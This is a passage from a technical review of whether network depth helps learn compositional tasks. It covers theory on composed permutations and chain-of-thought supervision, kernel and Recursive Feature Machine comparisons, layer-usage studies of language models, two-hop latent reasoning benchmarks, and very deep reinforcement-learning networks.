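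The task uses N objects and k rounds. Each round applies a hidden permutation, which is the same in every example, followed by a permutation given in the input. Suppose k = 2 and the starting object is 2. In the first round, the hidden permutation might send 2 to 4 and the given one 4 to 1. In the second, the hidden permutation might send 1 to 5 and the given one 5 to 3. The answer is then 3. The learner sees only the starting object, the given permutations and the answer.

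A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can represent the solution for k rounds. The first layer computes the result of one round from every starting point, the second combines these into results for two rounds, the third combines those into results for four, and so on. Sixteen rounds therefore take five layers.

Training on full-length examples alone does not find this solution efficiently. A learner that knows 15 of the 16 hidden permutations and guesses the last at random does no better than chance on average. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that any statistical-query learner needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. Allowing for the usual sampling error, this means that either the running time or the number of examples must be at least N raised to a multiple of k, even though about kN·log N examples are enough in principle to determine the hidden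 permutations.

Gradient descent learns the full task from about k⁴N⁶ examples if the training data also contain questions with one round, two rounds, four rounds and so on. These short questions can start at any round, so together they cover every hidden permutation. The table compares k⁴N⁶ with N^k for five objects, setting all unknown constants to one.

| Rounds k | Layers | With easier examples, k⁴N⁶ | Full-length examples only, N^k |
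|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 64 million | 390,625 |
| 16 | 5 | 1 billion | 153 billion |
| 32 | 6 | 16 billion | 2 × 10²² |

The guarantee is worse than the lower bound at k = 8, so the proved advantage appears only for longer chains.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved the same result for training on all lengths at once, without ordering the data by difficulty. Until a layer has learned something, it spreads its attention evenly over all positions, so its output contains no signal for the layer above. The layers therefore learn one after another.

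The proofs fix some of the network's weights in the right pattern, encode each input position in a convenient form, and use separate output weights for each question length. In an experiment without these aids, a standard transformer trained with Adam learned the four-round task from 100,000 examples that mixed one, two and four rounds, but the same kind of network failed when trained only on four-round questions.

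### How much intermediate supervision is enough?

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer, and their training data can include such steps. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that a chain of thought works because it splits a compositional task into parts that are each easy to learn. Wang, Nichani and colleagues cite proofs that a one-layer transformer can learn products of k bits from a polynomial number of examples if it is trained to predict the intermediate products. Ren, Dandi and colleagues note that someone who could see the hidden symbols in data from a Random Hierarchy Model could read off the rules.

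*CoT Information* (2025) gives a general theory of learning from inputs, intermediate steps and answers when the test counts only the final answers. The steps help because they can expose a wrong rule sooner. If the learner sees only answers, a rule that gives the wrong answer for 1 percent of inputs takes about 100 examples on average to rule out. If the rule also gets a step wrong on half of the inputs, seeing the steps reduces this to two examples on average. If its steps are wrong only when its answer is wrong, seeing them provides no extra information about that rule.

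*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies how the number of examples needed depends on the length of the reasoning. Its model applies one rule repeatedly, producing one word or symbol at a time. If an example has 100 steps and all of them are visible, the learner sees the rule applied 100 times, but if only the last step is visible, the learner has to infer the rule from the combined effect of all 100 applications.

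These theories are about the number of examples, but intermediate steps can help more by reducing computing time. Suppose the task is to learn the product of an unknown subset of 30 bits. Slightly more than 30 examples are enough to determine the subset without hints, and about 20 are enough when every running product is visible. The hints reduce the number of examples only slightly, but they shrink the search from about a billion subsets to at most 1,653 pairs per step.

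Danhofer and colleagues list the minimum amount of supervision needed as an open question. In the 30-bit example, the number of combinations to search rises quickly as the hints become sparser. If the data included the running product only after every third relevant bit, the learner would have to find three bits at a time, from up to 4,060 combinations. With a hint only after every tenth relevant bit, there would be up to 30 million combinations.

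## Do the results hold for real data and large models?

Nobody knows the intermediate features of a photograph or a paragraph, so researchers compare the accuracy of different methods or measure what each layer of a trained network contributes. To isolate the effect of depth, the compared networks must differ only in their number of layers, and few experiments on real data meet this condition.

### Kernels and trained networks on photographs

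The longest-running comparison uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Arora and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, calculated the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network in the lazy regime. The kernel's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than that of earlier kernel methods and 6 points lower than that of the corresponding finite-width network trained without batch normalization and similar aids. The kernel and the trained network had the same number of layers, so the 6-point gap reflects the network's finite width, including any features it learned, and doesn't measure the effect of depth.

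Later kernel methods did better. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images, and their kernel reached 91.2 percent accuracy. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) reports 92.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 72 percent on CIFAR-100, but these machines adjust the kernel at each layer during training, so they do learn features. Trained networks remain ahead, with residual networks passing 95 percent on CIFAR-10 around 2016 and the 34-layer network of Allen-Zhu and Li reaching 79.3 percent on CIFAR-100. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* does not include tests on ImageNet, a much larger set of high-resolution photographs, because the computation was not yet efficient enough.

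*Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) comes closer to testing the effect of depth by comparing convolutional kernels with each other. On CIFAR-10, kernels with more layers or larger patches beat a two-layer kernel and roughly matched a ten-layer one. Extra layers may help convolutional kernels a little, whereas they did almost nothing for the fully connected kernels of Bietti and Bach. Other design choices mattered more. A kernel that skipped positions instead of averaging over neighboring ones stayed below 40 percent accuracy with 10,000 training images.

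### Insensitivity to small deformations

In the theory of tree-structured data, a deep network succeeds by becoming insensitive to changes that don't affect the label, such as swapped synonyms and small shifts. Researchers can test for this insensitivity on photographs by stretching an image slightly and comparing the change in the network's output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. They can't test synonym swaps this way, because nobody knows which patches of a photograph are synonyms.

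Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks less sensitive to such deformations tend to classify images better. Convolutional networks become less sensitive during training. Fully connected networks become more sensitive, which may explain why fully connected networks often do better on images in the lazy regime. The finding agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation across architectures that differ in much more than depth. Petrini demonstrated insensitivity to synonyms only on artificial data.

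Images that strongly activate individual neurons also suggest a hierarchy of features. Chris Olah and colleagues generated such images for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which grow more complex and abstract from layer to layer. The images do not show that building features in stages reduced the number of examples the network needed.

### Learning features from tables without backpropagation

Data in tables, such as medical records or house prices, allow a more direct test of whether feature learning alone is enough. For years the standard method has been gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced a competitor in *Science* in 2024, the Recursive Feature Machine, which uses no backpropagation. The algorithm repeats two steps:

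1. Fit a kernel method f(x) = Σ αᵢ K_M(xᵢ, x) to the training examples xᵢ. The similarity K_M(x, x′) falls as the distance √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) grows. At the start M is the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Compute the gradient ∇f at every training example. It records how strongly the prediction reacts to each column of the table. Replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, called the average gradient outer product, and return to step 1.

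Suppose the target is (x₁ + x₂)² and the table has 50 independent Gaussian columns. The gradient of the target is 2(x₁ + x₂) for each of the first two columns and zero for the rest. The average outer product of the gradient, M, is therefore 8 in the four entries that involve only the first two columns and 0 elsewhere. With this M, the kernel depends on each row only through x₁ + x₂, so a row that starts (1, 2) is at distance zero from one that starts (3, 0). A real first fit is less accurate, so the irrelevant columns keep small weights that shrink over later rounds.

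The matrix M can only rescale columns and combine them linearly, so the machine can learn the directions of a multi-index model but not a nonlinear intermediate feature. In the three-layer example with d = 100, where the hidden feature compares the squared lengths of two halves of the input, M would give all 100 inputs similar weights, and the kernel would still have to solve a 100-dimensional problem.

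This limited kind of feature learning works well on tabular data. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) states that Recursive Feature Machines have set records on tabular benchmarks and closed the gap with neural networks on certain image tasks. A successor, *xRFM* (2025), uses a tree to divide the data into regions and fits a separate machine in each. It had the best results of 32 methods across 100 regression datasets, ahead of boosted trees and TabPFN v2, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables. Across 200 classification datasets, it beat boosted trees and was competitive with the best methods.

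These comparisons show that methods without stacked layers can match or beat deep networks on tabular data. One plausible reason is that table columns, such as age or income, are already meaningful features, which leaves few intermediate stages to learn. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of depth, though, because they change the whole learning method.

*Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) tests the effect of adding layers. Its networks stack blocks of random, untrained neurons and fit only the linear maps that turn each block's output into a correction to the features so far. On 91 tabular datasets with at most 200 columns, the stacked networks did better than a single random layer and better than residual networks trained end to end. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, had a slightly lower average error on the regression datasets but a worse average rank. Unlike the single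 random layer, the stacked networks also use the labels to shape their features, so their gain over that layer combines the effects of depth and feature learning.

### How language models use their layers

Language models are transformers with dozens of layers. Each layer contains several weight matrices and adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers the model keeps for each word or word fragment in the text. A model could use its layers to compose results, with each stage building on the last, or to make many small improvements to one prediction.

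Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found mostly small improvements in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Around the middle of the model, each layer's contribution shrank sharply relative to the residual stream. They then skipped single layers while the model processed grade-school math problems. Skipping a late layer changed the prediction for the current word about as much as skipping an early one, but it had almost no effect on the computations for later words. They concluded that the late layers adjust the probabilities of the next word and do not compute partial results for reuse.

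If a model composed results across its layers, it should rely more on late layers for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues tested this on competition math and on questions that chain several facts, with 20 examples at each difficulty level. The model relied on the same layers regardless of difficulty or the number of facts. They also fitted linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more steps.

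*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By one measure, the switch from building features to refining them occurs where the layers' outputs begin to reinforce the residual stream. On grade-school math, the switch came at layer 20 of 28 in a 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 46 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the way up in both. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning switched no later.

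The location of the switch depends heavily on the measure, though. Two other measures put it at layers 58 and 60 of the same 32-billion-parameter model. In a small model, one of these measures put it at layer 20 on one task and layer 1 on another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. Their models differ in width as well as depth.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares transformers with 12 to 32 layers, keeping everything else the same. In the deeper models, individual layers were less useful and easier to interchange. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, observed a similar pattern in models of protein sequences, where a subset of layers contributed most to the output and the rest made small refinements.

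### Averaging over similar layers

Deeper language models still perform better on the whole. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted the benchmark scores of 132 models even after they controlled for other measures of scale. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation that does not involve composition. They modeled the loss as a constant plus separate terms for width, depth and the amount of data, and fitted this model to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models. The depth term was proportional to the number of layers raised to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. If the true exponent is −1, going from 32 to 64 layers halves that term and leaves the other terms unchanged.

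Averaging would produce such a law. If each of ℓ layers makes a noisy estimate of the same correction, and the errors are independent, the error of the average is about 1/√ℓ. The loss grows with the squared error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When the larger network's layers had unrelated weights, the loss fell as 1/ℓ. When they shared the same weights, so that the computation changed smoothly from layer to layer, the loss eventually fell as 1/ℓ³. The language models resembled the first case.

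The separation of depth from width relies on a fitted formula, and Liu and colleagues cannot exclude other mechanisms that would give the same law. They also allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of similar layers perform different functions. For example, when a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", an earlier group of layers retrieves facts about the landmark and a later group extracts the city.

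Redundant layers would be consistent with the theory of compositional targets. In the hierarchy of Ren, Wang and Lee, 1,024 inputs need only ten stages, so an 80-layer network would have many more layers than it needs. The theorems predict that depth helps up to the number of stages in the task, but they give no reason to expect every further layer to compute something new.

### When models do compose in later layers

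In contrast, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle and deep layers does the most harm to reasoning and text generation, while the shallow layers matter most for retrieving information and for the probabilities the model assigns to text. This damage shows that the layers are necessary, but not that they build on each other's results.

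*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a better-controlled task. The model reads a chain of two to ten family relations and must state in one word how two people are related. For example, if Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Curth and colleagues converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, as if the remaining layers did nothing. In several of the larger models, accuracy began to rise a few layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. In most of the smaller models, it rose at the same layer for all lengths.

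They then trained older, smaller models on 1,000 of these stories. When training could change every weight, the models reached the answers to longer chains in later layers, as composition predicts, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When training made only limited changes to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled chains of 11 to 15 links, but they solved short and long chains at similar layers. So using more layers for longer chains did not guarantee that a model had learned a rule that works at every length.

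Curth and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because they averaged over many words of an answer and used looser definitions of difficulty. Csordás and colleagues also found that models trained from scratch on mathematics alone used deeper layers for deeper steps. The data and the training, and not only the number of layers, therefore seem to influence how a transformer uses its depth.

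### Questions that take two steps

The simplest test of composition is a question that chains two facts. To answer "What element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?", a model has to find the age, 86, and then the element, radon. If it must answer immediately, without writing out the age, its layers have to do both steps.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how readily ordinary training produces this skill in 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Each test listed the birth years of three people, paired each of them with a second person who shared that birth year, and asked when someone in the second group was born. When the text stated that person's birth year directly, every model repeated it with at least 99 percent accuracy. On the two-step version, almost all the models scored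 within five percentage points of the 33 percent expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50 percent, and most of that advantage vanished when unrelated text separated the statements.

The smallest of these models had 24 layers, far more than two lookups should need, so the failure is that training doesn't find the solution. In the theory of composed permutations, mixing short questions into the training data solved this kind of problem. Allen-Zhu similarly recommends adding simple multi-step examples early in training, but all 64 runs used the same general web text, so they don't test this advice. The runs also don't isolate the effect of depth, because the larger models were both deeper and wider.

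Larger commercial models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions built from facts they had learned in training. The table gives the January 2026 results.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. All the models were at or near chance on four steps. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt added meaningless text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after each question. This raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 percent, possibly because it gave the model more positions at which to compute. Users cannot turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt marked any answer that included it as wrong. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated the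 scores. The companies do not publish the models' layer counts, and the models also differ in size and training data, so these results do not show that depth caused the improvement.

A correct answer does not prove that the model combined the facts in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined the hidden states of two open models on questions they answered correctly and found that the final answer can become readable in an earlier layer than the intermediate facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts so that they could not have memorized the answers. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

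### Very deep networks in reinforcement learning

Outside artificial targets, the clearest gains from depth come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting. Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones to control simulated robots that had to reach given goals. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses no demonstrations or shaped rewards. The network learns to distinguish states that follow an action in the same run from states in other runs, and the agent chooses actions that make its goal a likely future state.

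Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance two- to fivefold on robot-arm tasks, more than 20-fold in some long mazes and more than 50-fold on tasks with a humanoid robot. On the humanoid U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. Depth also helped more than width. On all three tasks used to compare them, a network with 8 layers of 256 neurons outperformed one with 4 layers of 2,048.

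A deeper agent also explores more and so collects better data, which alone could explain the gain. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues separated exploration from learning by having one network explore while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its recorded experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Depth therefore improved learning from given data, but only if the data covered enough of the environment.

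In a maze, the 4-layer network rated states roughly by their straight-line distance to the goal, even across a wall, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the path around the wall. Distance along a path is a nonlinear feature of position that a network could compute in stages from shorter distances, so the result looks like hierarchical learning. In another test, the agents trained only on goals at most three units away, and some of the 64-layer networks then reached goals six units away. But Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not identify intermediate features in the layers, so hierarchical learning is a conjecture here.

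Whether extra layers help depends on the method. Several standard algorithms, which learn by comparing successive estimates of future reward, gained nothing from extra layers or got worse. Contrastive learning from a fixed set of recorded data also benefited little. Even so, *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the contrastive method as the main goal-reaching algorithm that improves consistently with depth.

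Other changes can replace some of the layers. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports that when the network evaluates sequences of three actions instead of single ones, 2 layers do about as well as 16 on a difficult maze. On the humanoid task, the advantage of action sequences persisted as the networks became deeper. In *ANCRe* (2026), 16-layer networks with a different arrangement of connections between layers matched or beat standard 64-layer networks. A task that seems to need 64 layers may therefore need fewer in a better-designed network.

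### Why the theorems do not apply directly

The formulas for sample complexity depend on quantities that nobody can measure in natural data. Predicting how many photographs a network needs with the formula for tree-structured data would require knowing the number of levels, the number of synonyms for each hidden symbol, and how strongly those synonyms correlate with the label. Without these values, an experiment can agree with the theory in general terms but can hardly refute it.

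Practitioners also rarely change depth alone. Allen-Zhu's models grew from 24 to 32 layers as their width doubled from 2,048 to 4,096, and each of the largest runs cost about $100,000. At that price, few researchers can train a separate model for every combination of depth and width. Zhao points out that in reinforcement learning the data distribution also changes, whereas the theorems on supervised learning assume it is fixed.

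The recent theorems on deep networks also don't cover a standard transformer trained end to end on natural text or images. Each relies on artificial data, layerwise training or weights fixed in advance. A theorem for the standard case would require a mathematical description of natural data.
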